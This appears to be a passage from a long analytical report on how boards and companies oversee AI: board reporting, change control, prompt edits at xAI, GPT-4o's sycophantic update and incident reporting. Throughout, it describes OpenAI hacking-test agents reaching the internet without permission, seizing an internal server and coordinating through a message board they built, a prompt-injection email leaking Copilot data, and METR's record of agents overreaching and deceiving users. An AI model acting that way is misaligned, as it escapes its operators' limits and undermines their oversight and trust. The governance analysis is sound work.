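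Bafus and colleagues expect courts to treat AI much as they have begun to treat cybersecurity, where a court said in 2021 that the harm from ignoring safeguards increasingly calls for board oversight. The outcome may depend on legislation, because Delaware judges give directors wide latitude over business risks and much less over breaking the law. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) says that AI regulation is too fragmented to give directors a baseline for compliance. If so, a board that tolerates a risky but lawful AI system faces little risk of liability under *Caremark*, and each new AI statute would strengthen the duty of oversight.

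### What a board report on AI should contain

The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, gives more practical advice in its guide for directors, *Implementing AI Governance* (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025). The guide recommends that boards ask management for a map of the AI tools in use, the data each can reach and the controls on it. The map should include AI features that someone has turned on in software the company already owned. The guide also suggests counting the unapproved tools that audits find, which gives directors some idea of how much the map leaves out.

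A useful report would also cover what has changed since the last one, what has gone wrong and what is still unresolved. The table lists these parts, with example entries that OpenAI's staff could have written on 6 July 2026, the day before the company resumed its hacking tests.

| Part of the report | What directors need from it | Possible entry for 6 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems live | What is running, who uses it and who owns it | Research models, used only inside OpenAI, for tests of hacking ability |
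| Changes | New models, tools, settings and suppliers | New training run since 11 June; internal server rebuilt |
| Permissions | What each system may reach, and whether it has gone further | Agents should have no internet access, but reached the internet in May |
| Incidents | Harm, near misses and the response | Alert on 27 June, after which the run continued; agents found in control of a server on 5 July |
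| Open risks | What nobody has explained or fixed, and any decision due | Agents on separate tasks are helping one another; should tests resume? |

Someone at OpenAI knew each of these facts by 6 July. But a report based only on what the leaders of the outage response knew would have left out the most important risk. The person who signs the report has to collect information from other teams as well as from direct subordinates.

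Sandlin and colleagues suggest that quarterly reports may be too infrequent for AI and that some boards may want them monthly or every two weeks. Even with reports every two weeks, a board could have received none in the two days between OpenAI's discovery of the compromised server and the restart. Boeing's arrangement handles urgent news better because it combines regular reports with immediate notice of serious incidents.

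### How many boards receive such reports

Surveys from 2025 suggest that boards discuss AI far more often than they receive structured information about it. Some of the survey figures come from the *AI Governance Playbook*, published in January 2026 by EqualAI, a nonprofit that advises companies on AI.

| Practice | Share | Survey and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sets aside agenda time for AI | 62% | NACD 2025, 211 respondents |
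| Has written AI oversight into committee charters | 25% | NACD 2025, 211 respondents |
| Has audited where the company uses AI | 21% | NACD 2025, 211 respondents |
| Has AI on the agenda at every meeting | 17% | Deloitte 2025, sample size not given by EqualAI |
| Has set AI metrics for management's reports | 6% | Survey and sample size not given by EqualAI |

The last row comes closest to measuring whether directors receive the regular report described above, but it has the weakest sourcing. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook* also gives 23% for the audit of AI use, but NACD's guide gives 21%. NACD reports 23% for a different question, whether boards have assessed how AI might disrupt the business, so EqualAI may have mixed up the two figures.

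The 21% is about 44 of the 211 respondents. In a random sample that size, the true share would probably lie between 15% and 27%. Directors who answer a survey from their professional association may well be more diligent than average, which would make the real figure lower. Either way, most boards that discuss AI have never checked where their company uses it. The share of boards with AI on the agenda has grown quickly from 28% in 2023, according to EqualAI, and reporting may catch up.

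### The reporting lines at OpenAI and Anthropic

The leading AI companies have more formal arrangements than most. Both revise them often, so the date of each document matters.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, staff write up what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. The Safety Advisory Group reviews their findings and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can follow the process and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, on terms that included the committee's power to halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

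The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit without shareholders, so the committee's members probably could not be sued for their work there the way Blue Bell's directors were. The attorney general would have to enforce their duties instead.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives a central role to one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Staff report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the officer and the chief executive decide whether to proceed. Before going ahead, they share the decision and the underlying reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors. The officer must also promptly tell the board about any breach of the policy that poses a material risk. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so some of these steps may have changed.

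Anthropic's version is closer to the ideal of one accountable person. The drawback is that the post has gone to co-founders, who have a large stake in the company's next model. OpenAI's advisory group offers a second opinion, but the chief executive can reject it.

Both reporting lines work best for planned decisions, because they begin when staff assess a model or someone proposes to release it. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June involved neither an assessment nor a proposed release, and it went no further than the on-call staff. Anthropic's rule on breaches could cover an event like that if someone recognized it as a breach.

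### Dependence on the people being overseen

Directors therefore rely on the people they are supposed to supervise. Bafus and colleagues, who favour reporting through management, acknowledge that directors "depend almost entirely on management" for their information. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which managers set the terms of their own oversight. Blue Bell's directors heard about two inspections, both favourable. Toner made a similar complaint about the ChatGPT launch. Managers have many reasons to soften bad news, and the law does little to make directors look for it. Strine cites an earlier case in which executives deliberately hid the backdating of stock options from a board's audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors.

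Defenders reply that a board can decide in advance what managers must tell it. Boeing's 24-hour rule, for example, takes the choice of timing away from the chief executive. The wording of such a rule matters a great deal. A rule to report "any serious safety concern" would have achieved nothing at OpenAI on 27 June, because the on-call staff did not think the matter serious enough to stop the run. A rule to report any agent that reaches the internet without permission would have applied in late May, and a rule to report any agent that takes control of an internal server would have applied on 5 July, in time for directors to ask about the restart.

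Rules this literal will also produce false alarms, and if directors receive too many, they will ask managers to go back to choosing which notices to pass on. A board could limit the burden by keeping the list of triggers short and sending the notices to one director with the expertise to assess them.

Directors can also question staff themselves or send in internal auditors, but Boeing's experience suggests that they often don't. Its heads of engineering and safety for commercial aircraft first presented to the board in April 2019, after both crashes. A new committee then held 18 fact-finding sessions with experts, and Edmund Giambastiani, a retired admiral, was the only director present at more than half of them. The later settlement committed Boeing to having at least three directors with expertise in aviation, engineering or product safety. Few boards could meet an equivalent requirement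 for AI, since 66% of respondents to the Deloitte survey cited by EqualAI said their boards had little or no knowledge or experience of it.

Goodwin suggests that AI tools could narrow the gap by helping directors scrutinize their board papers. Such tools would help directors find bad news buried on page 80 of a report, but not bad news that never reached the report's author.

What directors learn also depends on whom they question. If a director had called the leaders of OpenAI's response on 6 July, they could have answered every question honestly without mentioning the agents' message board. The responders who had investigated the 27 June alert could have told the director about the message board.

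## The case for recording every change before it goes live

Boeing's managers could not report the missing bolts because nobody had recorded removing them. People in process safety, medical devices and bank risk management would start from that problem. They argue that leaders can know what is running only if everything is recorded before it starts running.

Chemical engineers often teach this point with the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, England. Workers had removed a cracked reactor and connected the reactors on either side of it with a temporary pipe, which no qualified engineer had properly designed. The pipe failed about two months later, and the explosion killed 28 people. Everyone at the plant could see the pipe, but no procedure required anyone to check whether it was safe.

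### From request to review

Change control makes that check routine. Suppose a wholesaler's AI assistant reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments for a clerk to send, and the finance manager wants the assistant to send the payments itself. She files a request that describes the change, her reasons and how to undo it.

A risk officer then assigns the request a risk class based on how bad a mistake could be, whether the company could reverse it, and whether a person would check the assistant's work first. The company may never recover money sent to a fraudster, so this request goes in the highest class. A request to let the assistant sort invoices by date would go in the lowest.

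The class determines who has to approve. For payments, that might be an executive outside the finance department, who agrees on condition that the assistant pays only known suppliers and no more than $2,000 at a time. Staff add the new permission and limit to the assistant's inventory entry, and notify the clerks, the fraud team and anyone else who needs to know. The permission takes effect only after they have done this. A month later, a reviewer compares the assistant's actions with the predictions in the request and decides whether it keeps the permission.

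If staff record changes in a quarterly update, after the changes have gone live, the inventory can be wrong for three months at a time. The payment software can instead refuse any assistant whose permission is not in the inventory, so that staff have to record the permission before the assistant can use it.

### Chemical plants, medical devices and banks

American chemical plants have had a legal duty to control changes since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal workplace-safety regulator, issued *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The duty applies to plants holding more than set quantities of dangerous chemicals, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine. The current text, published in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), was in force in August 2026. Before changing a process, an employer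 must address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, how long the change will last and who must authorize it. The employer must also notify and train affected workers before the process restarts. After a significant modification, it must review safety before reintroducing dangerous chemicals. Employers must check their own compliance at least every three years.

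The duty does not cover "replacements in kind", such as a new valve built to the same specification as the old one. But it can cover more than equipment. *Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the law firm Fisher Phillips, cites a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which reorganizations, staffing changes and budget revisions may need review if they affect safety. By that standard, an AI company that cut its weekend security staff would have to assess the cut as a change.

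OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July 2026. A chemical plant making a comparable restart would need a safety review. Such a review might still have failed at OpenAI, because it mainly checks whether equipment, procedures and training are in order, and OpenAI had already rebuilt the compromised server.

A medical device manufacturer might want to retrain its AI software several times a year, and filing a new application with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each time would be slow. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes its intended changes and how it will assess them, as the law firm Knobbe Martens explains. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

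For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and to release each version only if it still finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed test set. To make the software look for tumours as well, the maker would have to go back to the regulator.

The FDA issued its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, but manufacturers still need the agency's authorization to sell most devices it covers. A change control plan is attractive for AI because it gives the regulator a say over a whole series of changes in advance. However, the regulator no longer considers each change separately, so it depends on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly and to recognize when a change falls outside the plan.

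Bank supervisors have concentrated on the inventory, with mostly statistical models in mind, such as formulas for estimating whether a borrower will default. On 17 April 2026, federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with a looser version. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes a model inventory as common industry practice. Under the guidance, an effective inventory holds enough information to understand the risks of the models, both individually and together. The guidance also covers models bought from vendors, whose code the bank may never see. A bank with an urgent need can use a model before validating it, but should tell the relevant people about the model's limitations and restrict or closely monitor its use.

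This guidance has two large gaps. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, confirms both points in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and says a request for information about banks' use of AI will follow. Until then, banks are supposed to rely on their own governance for the systems whose capabilities change most often.

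The same office partly filled the second gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "super intelligence" following an executive order. OCC (2026) suggests classifying AI by the consequences of failure, the power it is given and the degree of human oversight. A simple agent that can initiate transactions could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes what a bank may document before deployment and after any material change: the system's purpose, who can use it, what data it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review or suspend it. The bank may also include significant changes in its internal reports.

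The framework imposes no requirements, but examiners can still influence banks by asking questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use. A bank that expects an examiner to ask for a list of its AI agents has a good reason to keep one.

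### Capabilities that change while the model stays the same

All three systems assume that someone can tell when a change has happened. In a chemical plant, a new capability usually requires new equipment or materials. An AI system can gain one when someone changes a setting or edits a prompt (the instructions a model receives). A supplier can also put a new model behind an old product name. That looks like a replacement in kind, but the new model may behave quite differently.

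The wholesaler's assistant could start sending payments in at least three ways. The finance manager could grant it access to the payment system, as in the request above. The software supplier could add a payment feature that is on by default and uses the bank connection the assistant already has for checking balances. Or a clerk could change the assistant's instructions from "prepare payments" to "pay any invoice that matches an order", which would work if whoever installed the assistant gave it a clerk's account with payment rights. The table shows which review triggers would catch each one.

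| Trigger for a review | Manager grants access | Supplier adds a feature | Clerk edits the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model | No | No | No |
| New permission | Yes | No | No |
| Supplier's notice of a new default | No | Yes, if someone reads it | No |
| Edited instructions | No | No | Yes |
| First attempt at a new type of action | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A company that reviews only new models would miss all three. The last trigger catches them all because it depends on what the assistant tries to do. Ideally, the payment system would hold the assistant's first payment until a person approves it, since a log read the next morning would reveal the change only after the money had gone. But the company can do this only if it controls the system that carries out the action, and it may not if the supplier runs the whole product.

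A supplier can change a product by changing a default, as Microsoft did with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. In September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models in Copilot to business customers whose administrators opted in. From 7 January 2026, according to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, it turned the models on by default for most commercial customers but left them off by default in the European Union and the United Kingdom. Microsoft let administrators change the setting. It also made Anthropic a subprocessor (a subcontractor that handles customers' data) under Microsoft's own contract terms.

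Microsoft told administrators about the change beforehand. But an administrator may receive many product notices, and the people responsible for a company's data may read none of them. If a law firm's inventory recorded that Copilot used only OpenAI's models, that entry could have become wrong on 7 January without anyone at the firm doing anything. A customer can reduce this risk with a contract clause that requires suppliers to leave new AI features off until the customer turns them on. Large customers are more likely to get such a clause than small ones.

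### The GPT-4o update and the Grok prompts

Change control can also fail when a company knows exactly what it is changing. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI edited the model's prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

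OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, that the update had gone through its usual review. Automated tests looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery, and it launched the update because of the favourable results. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle.

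A complete record would not have prevented this, because the people who approved the release knew about the update and the testers' unease. They had put the update in too low a risk class and given too little weight to evidence that was hard to quantify. OpenAI's remedies addressed both mistakes. It promised to treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users test updates early, develop tests for flattery, and announce even subtle updates.

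Elon Musk's company xAI had a more basic problem in 2025, when, by its own account, people twice changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without approval. In February, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without approval, and the company reversed it. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, and had circumvented its review process.

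xAI therefore had a review process in May, but an employee could evidently change the live product without going through it. The joint review that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up had the same weakness when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without clearance. A company can fix this technically by giving nobody the power to publish a prompt alone. xAI promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, as well as a monitoring team working around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

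In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, to code that fed instructions to the model, and said the underlying model was not at fault. It removed the old code responsible and published the new prompt. Journalists had found an instruction, recently added to Grok's public prompts, not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them. Publishing prompts helped outsiders investigate, but it did not prevent the change, and the published prompts did not include all the instructions that shaped Grok's answers.

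### How accurate inventories are

The best public evidence on inventories comes from the US government, which has required most civilian agencies to list their uses of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the lists in December 2023. Of 23 agencies, 20 reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every use. The other 15 agencies' lists had gaps or errors, such as omitting a project's stage or including things that turned out not to be AI.

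For a February 2024 report on the Department of Homeland Security, auditors examined the two cybersecurity systems in the department's AI inventory. Officials told them that one was not AI. The department reviewed entries before adding them but acknowledged that it did not check whether each was AI.

These findings understate the problem in one respect, because an auditor who starts from a list can find wrong entries fairly easily but has to search the agency's computers and contracts to find systems nobody listed. But many of the errors were missing details, and an official trying to find out whether an agency used AI for a given purpose could often have managed with an incomplete entry.

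The government's combined inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses when first published, up from about 700 in the public list for 2023. Agencies were adopting more AI, but they were also following new reporting instructions, so it is hard to know how much of the increase was real growth. The 2023 figure is also hard to reconcile with the 1,200 that the auditors counted from earlier reports. Agencies disagree about whether a planned project, or a chatbot inside a larger product, counts as a use of AI.

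Software can build a better inventory from what is actually running than officials can by asking colleagues once a year. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described such a system. The system connects every job in the company's research infrastructure in which a model produces output, including training and evaluation, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI built it to stop model output if the system itself fails, which should make it hard for a job to continue unnoticed.

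Such a list would have helped the people handling the July outage, who needed to know which agents were running and where, but it would not have explained why agents on separate tasks were cooperating. Few other companies could build an equivalent for all their AI, because much of it runs on suppliers' computers.

### Delay and unapproved use

Critics of change control say that approvals slow good work and lead people to make other changes in secret. Reasonable evidence supports the first complaint. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, used surveys of software teams to compare ways of approving changes. Teams that needed approval from a manager or committee outside the team released software more slowly and took longer to recover from failures, yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes. The book concluded that such approval was worse than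 none, and recommended review by colleagues combined with automated tests.

This is a serious challenge, but the surveys show only correlation, which could arise because companies impose outside approval on their most troubled systems. Forsgren and her colleagues also measured failures such as outages, and a committee that is bad at spotting a programming error may still be good at questioning whether an assistant should be able to send money.

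Staff use AI that their employers have not approved. In a 2024 survey of 6,000 office workers in the United States, Britain and Germany, Software AG found that half used AI tools their employer had not provided. Of these, 46% said they would continue even if their employer banned the tools. A third said that their IT department did not offer the tools they needed. Software AG sells products for managing business software, so it benefits from alarm about unapproved AI, but a larger academic study is consistent with its findings. Researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the accountants KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and reported in 2025 that 57% of employees who used AI at work had hidden it. Executives who rely on an inventory of approved tools will miss unapproved use, and they already tend to underestimate how much their staff use AI.

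The surveys do not show that approvals cause secrecy. People also hide AI use because they fear looking lazy or replaceable, and many firms with widespread unapproved use have hardly any approval process. But the 46% figure suggests that much of the use would continue under a ban, and the company would know less about it. An employer would probably learn more by offering a good approved tool and letting staff register others without penalty.

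Defenders of change control accept much of this but reply that only risky changes should have to wait. A low-risk change could go live immediately if software records it. A moderate one might need a colleague's agreement the same day. An outside approver would review only the few changes that let a system do something new and hard to reverse. The wholesaler could also copy the medical-device plan and approve a range of changes in advance. It could then raise the payment limit from $2,000 to $2,500 without a new request, but would still need one to add foreign suppliers.

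Tiers give people a reason to describe their own changes as minor, and even an honest judgement can be wrong, as OpenAI's was about GPT-4o. The company can limit misclassification by basing the tier on facts that software can check, such as whether the system can now move money, contact outsiders or reach the internet. Those checks would have caught the payment permission but missed GPT-4o's flattery, because detecting it required someone to judge how the model behaved.

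### OpenAI's review before staff use

The GPT-4o update went to the public, but a frontier model can be risky before it has any customers. OpenAI now reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes safeguards for each stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff use them, and protects against misuse on a larger scale after release.

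Reviewing a model before staff use it is better than reviewing it only before public launch, because internal deployment becomes a recorded, dated decision that someone can refuse. But a single review cannot find everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes giving some staff a model trained to work on long tasks. They encountered new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Starting with a small group and reviewing again after some use would be sensible for any new model.

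The review also comes too late for accidents during research, such as the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, proposes an earlier check. Companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by reward) on a frontier model. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those used in other safety-critical industries, but concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

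If OpenAI had applied this rule to its June training run, whoever wrote the document could have addressed the agents' message board only after hearing about it from the team that saw it in May. The message board would not have appeared in any record of changes, because the agents built it themselves.

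## The case for fast, blame-free incident reporting

Some of OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board when the leaders handling the July outage did not. This would not surprise specialists in aviation and patient safety, where the first person to notice trouble is often someone doing the work, such as a pilot who misreads a chart or a nurse who picks up the wrong drug. These specialists argue that workers will report what they notice if reporting is easy, does not put their careers at risk and leads to improvements they can see.

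American aviation learned the value of such reports from an accident. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

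### How NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System works

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by setting up a national reporting programme. It brought in NASA to run the programme because people would be reluctant to confess to the agency that could punish them, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

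Anyone involved in aviation can report an incident or hazard to NASA, online or by post. NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of them, and most of the rest came from private pilots and flight attendants. Controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent fewer than 300.

The FAA offers limited immunity to people who report incidents. If a pilot strays into restricted airspace by mistake and reports it to NASA within ten days, the FAA can still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, she gets no immunity if she acted deliberately, if the event involved a crime or an accident, if it showed that she was not competent to fly, or if the FAA has found another violation by her in the past five years.

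Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen each report within five working days. They combine reports of the same event and choose which reports need fuller study. An analyst can phone the reporter with questions, which would be impossible if reports were submitted anonymously. NASA then returns the strip of the form bearing the reporter's name as proof of filing. It removes other identifying details, destroys the original report and puts the edited account in a public database.

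If a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an Alert Bulletin to whoever can fix it, or a For Your Information Notice if the matter is less urgent. It also discusses selected alerts with the FAA in a monthly teleconference. NASA cannot order anyone to act, but organizations often respond. For example, after a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the edge of the runway.

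The system received about 400 reports a month at first. By April 2026 it generally received more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. The other reports can still be useful for research and training, and they contributed to the 1981 rule against non-essential cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight. But NASA acknowledges that nobody can count the accidents the system has prevented.

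ASRS is also slow by the standards of an AI company. If a pilot takes the full ten days to report and screening takes another five working days, more than two weeks may pass before an analyst acts. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after finding agents in control of a server. A company that copied ASRS would need a much faster route for urgent reports, such as a duty officer any employee can call.

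### Just culture

The FAA's exceptions reflect what safety specialists call just culture. An organization with a just culture does not punish people for honest mistakes but still holds them responsible for reckless or deliberate violations, so "blame-free" is a slight exaggeration. A former head of air traffic services, writing in a newsletter from GAJSC (2025), a safety group for private aviation, says just culture encourages staff to admit unintentional errors without fear for their performance reviews.

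A just culture would protect the on-call staff who misjudged OpenAI's alert of 27 June, but not the xAI employee who bypassed the company's review process to change Grok's prompt.

A harder case would be an engineer who switches off a slow monitoring tool to meet a deadline, as his colleagues routinely do. He acted deliberately, so the FAA's terms would not protect him. But if the company disciplines him for reporting it, his colleagues will keep quiet and the company will not learn how often its monitors are off. The company could reasonably offer an amnesty for past shortcuts like this and enforce the rule afterwards.

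### What an AI incident report contains

An AI company first has to decide what to count. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that "did or could have caused harm", which covers near misses. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is more specific. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near-miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

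An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instructions has not caused a control incident under this definition, because someone did instruct it. Investigators need the right evidence to recognize such a case. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes how testers extracted private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email containing malicious instructions. Anyone who saw the leaked data but not the email might have concluded the assistant acted on its own. The paper argues that existing incident reports rely too heavily on public information, which leaves out evidence such as an agent's written reasoning and browsing history.

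Suppose a hospital uses an AI assistant to text patients appointment reminders. Overnight, the supplier installs an update that also lets the assistant cancel appointments. A receptionist stops it just in time and files this report.

| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Reminder assistant, version 5.2, installed last night |
| Permissions | Reads the diary and texts patients; since the update, can cancel appointments |
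| Behaviour | Queued 212 cancellations for patients who had not confirmed, including nine due for chemotherapy |
| Detection | Receptionist saw the queue at 7:30 a.m., half an hour before the assistant would have cancelled the appointments |
| Harm | None |
| Near miss | Yes: no automatic check would have stopped the cancellations |

She should attach the assistant's instructions and its log. The entry on detection is worth including even though nobody was harmed, because it shows that the hospital was relying on luck. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a public list run by a security vendor, similarly records whether a safeguard existed and whether it worked.

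The hospital then needs a severity level to decide who hears about the report. The federal agencies advise AI developers to set criteria and scores in advance, but they leave designing a common score to future work. The hospital could use a simple scale.

| Level | Harm | Who hears, and how soon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The system's owner, within a week |
| 2 | Minor harm that staff can undo | The owner and a risk officer, by the next working day |
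| 3 | Serious harm to one person, or minor harm to many | The responsible executive, within four hours |
| 4 | Serious harm to several people | The chief executive and the chair of the board, within an hour |

The hospital rates a near miss one level below the harm it nearly caused. Nine missed chemotherapy sessions would be level 4, so this report is level 3, and an executive hears of it by lunchtime. She can have the supplier turn off the new feature that afternoon. If the hospital rated only the harm that occurred, the report would be level 1, and the system's owner might read it a week later, after the assistant had queued cancellations on several more mornings.

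Dropping a near miss by one level is arbitrary, and a more cautious hospital would score it as if the harm had happened. Either way, the receptionist may not know which appointments are for chemotherapy, so she should describe what she saw and leave the scoring to the risk officer.

### How much harm hospital reports miss

Hospitals have long asked staff to report incidents, and the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured how much goes unreported. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* found that a quarter of hospitalized patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, suffered harm in October 2018. The inspector general's staff then checked whether hospitals had recorded 299 harmful events, found among a sample of 770 Medicare patients, in their incident reports or another surveillance system.

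Hospitals had missed 49% of the events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* (July 2025). This method is much better than counting reports because the investigators started with harm they already knew about. In 2012, the same office found that hospitals missed 86%. Some of the improvement may come from a broader test, since the later study credited hospitals for surveillance as well as reports.

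Fear may not be the main reason hospitals miss harm events. Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that staff did not consider the event to be harm in 46% of the missed cases. Since hospitals missed about half of all harm events, this reason accounts for more than a fifth of the total. In other cases, staff said that recording such events was not standard practice. The inspector general blamed narrow definitions of harm for many of these omissions.

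Hospitals also investigated few of the harm events they captured and made improvements after even fewer, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. A nurse who never sees a report lead to anything has little reason to write the next one. Hospitals also passed few of the events they captured on to federal and state authorities, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of residents' falls that led to major injury and a hospital stay, according to a study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

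### Why a rising count may be good news

The number of incident reports depends on both how many incidents happen and what share of them people report. If reports double from 20 to 40 in a quarter, a director can't tell from the count alone whether the system has become more dangerous. The 20 reports could be a fifth of 100 incidents, and the 40 could be half of 80. In that case the system has become safer and the company knows more about it.

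Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, studied drug errors in eight hospital units and expected to find fewer errors in units with better leadership and working relationships. But in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she reported that units whose members rated their nurse manager more highly had higher rates of detected errors. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

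Edmondson asked a second researcher, who did not know her findings, to observe and interview staff. In the two units with the most reported mistakes, nurses told him that mistakes were "natural and normal to document". Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a more punitive unit who "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad" after making an error. Edmondson concluded that staff in some units were more willing to report errors than in others, and that this willingness might affect the detected error rate more than the actual number of errors did.

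With only eight units, she could not rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients in the units with more errors. But her finding is a good reason not to reward managers for low incident counts, because the easiest way to lower the count is to discourage reports.

A falling count is just as ambiguous. Reports from charter operators to the Air Charter Safety Foundation fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June, and regulatory violations fell from six to none. In its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025), the foundation suggested that safety might have improved but acknowledged that members might instead be reporting less. Counts can also fall because there is less flying. Reports to NASA fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic.

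Directors should ask for the number of incidents per thousand tasks, with near misses counted separately from incidents that caused harm. If near-miss reports rise while harm stays flat or falls, staff are probably reporting more. If both rise, the system may be getting worse.

### AI incident reports in 2025 and 2026

AI developers have only recently begun to share this kind of information. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to tell one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that the details of how they used the agreement were unclear. At the end of November 2026, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding for themselves what, when and how to report after an AI system breaks out.

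The most systematic public record is *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, one of the research groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. It covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. Both scores depend on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. Of the 44 agents, 25 showed some overreach and some deception, and five took steps that might have fooled a user even on closer inspection.

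METR found 18 of the cases in its own tests and 24 in public documents. Companies that took part in its risk assessment shared the other two anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's published accounts of its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Edmondson's study suggests that this difference is better explained by Anthropic writing more down than by its models misbehaving seven times as often as OpenAI's.

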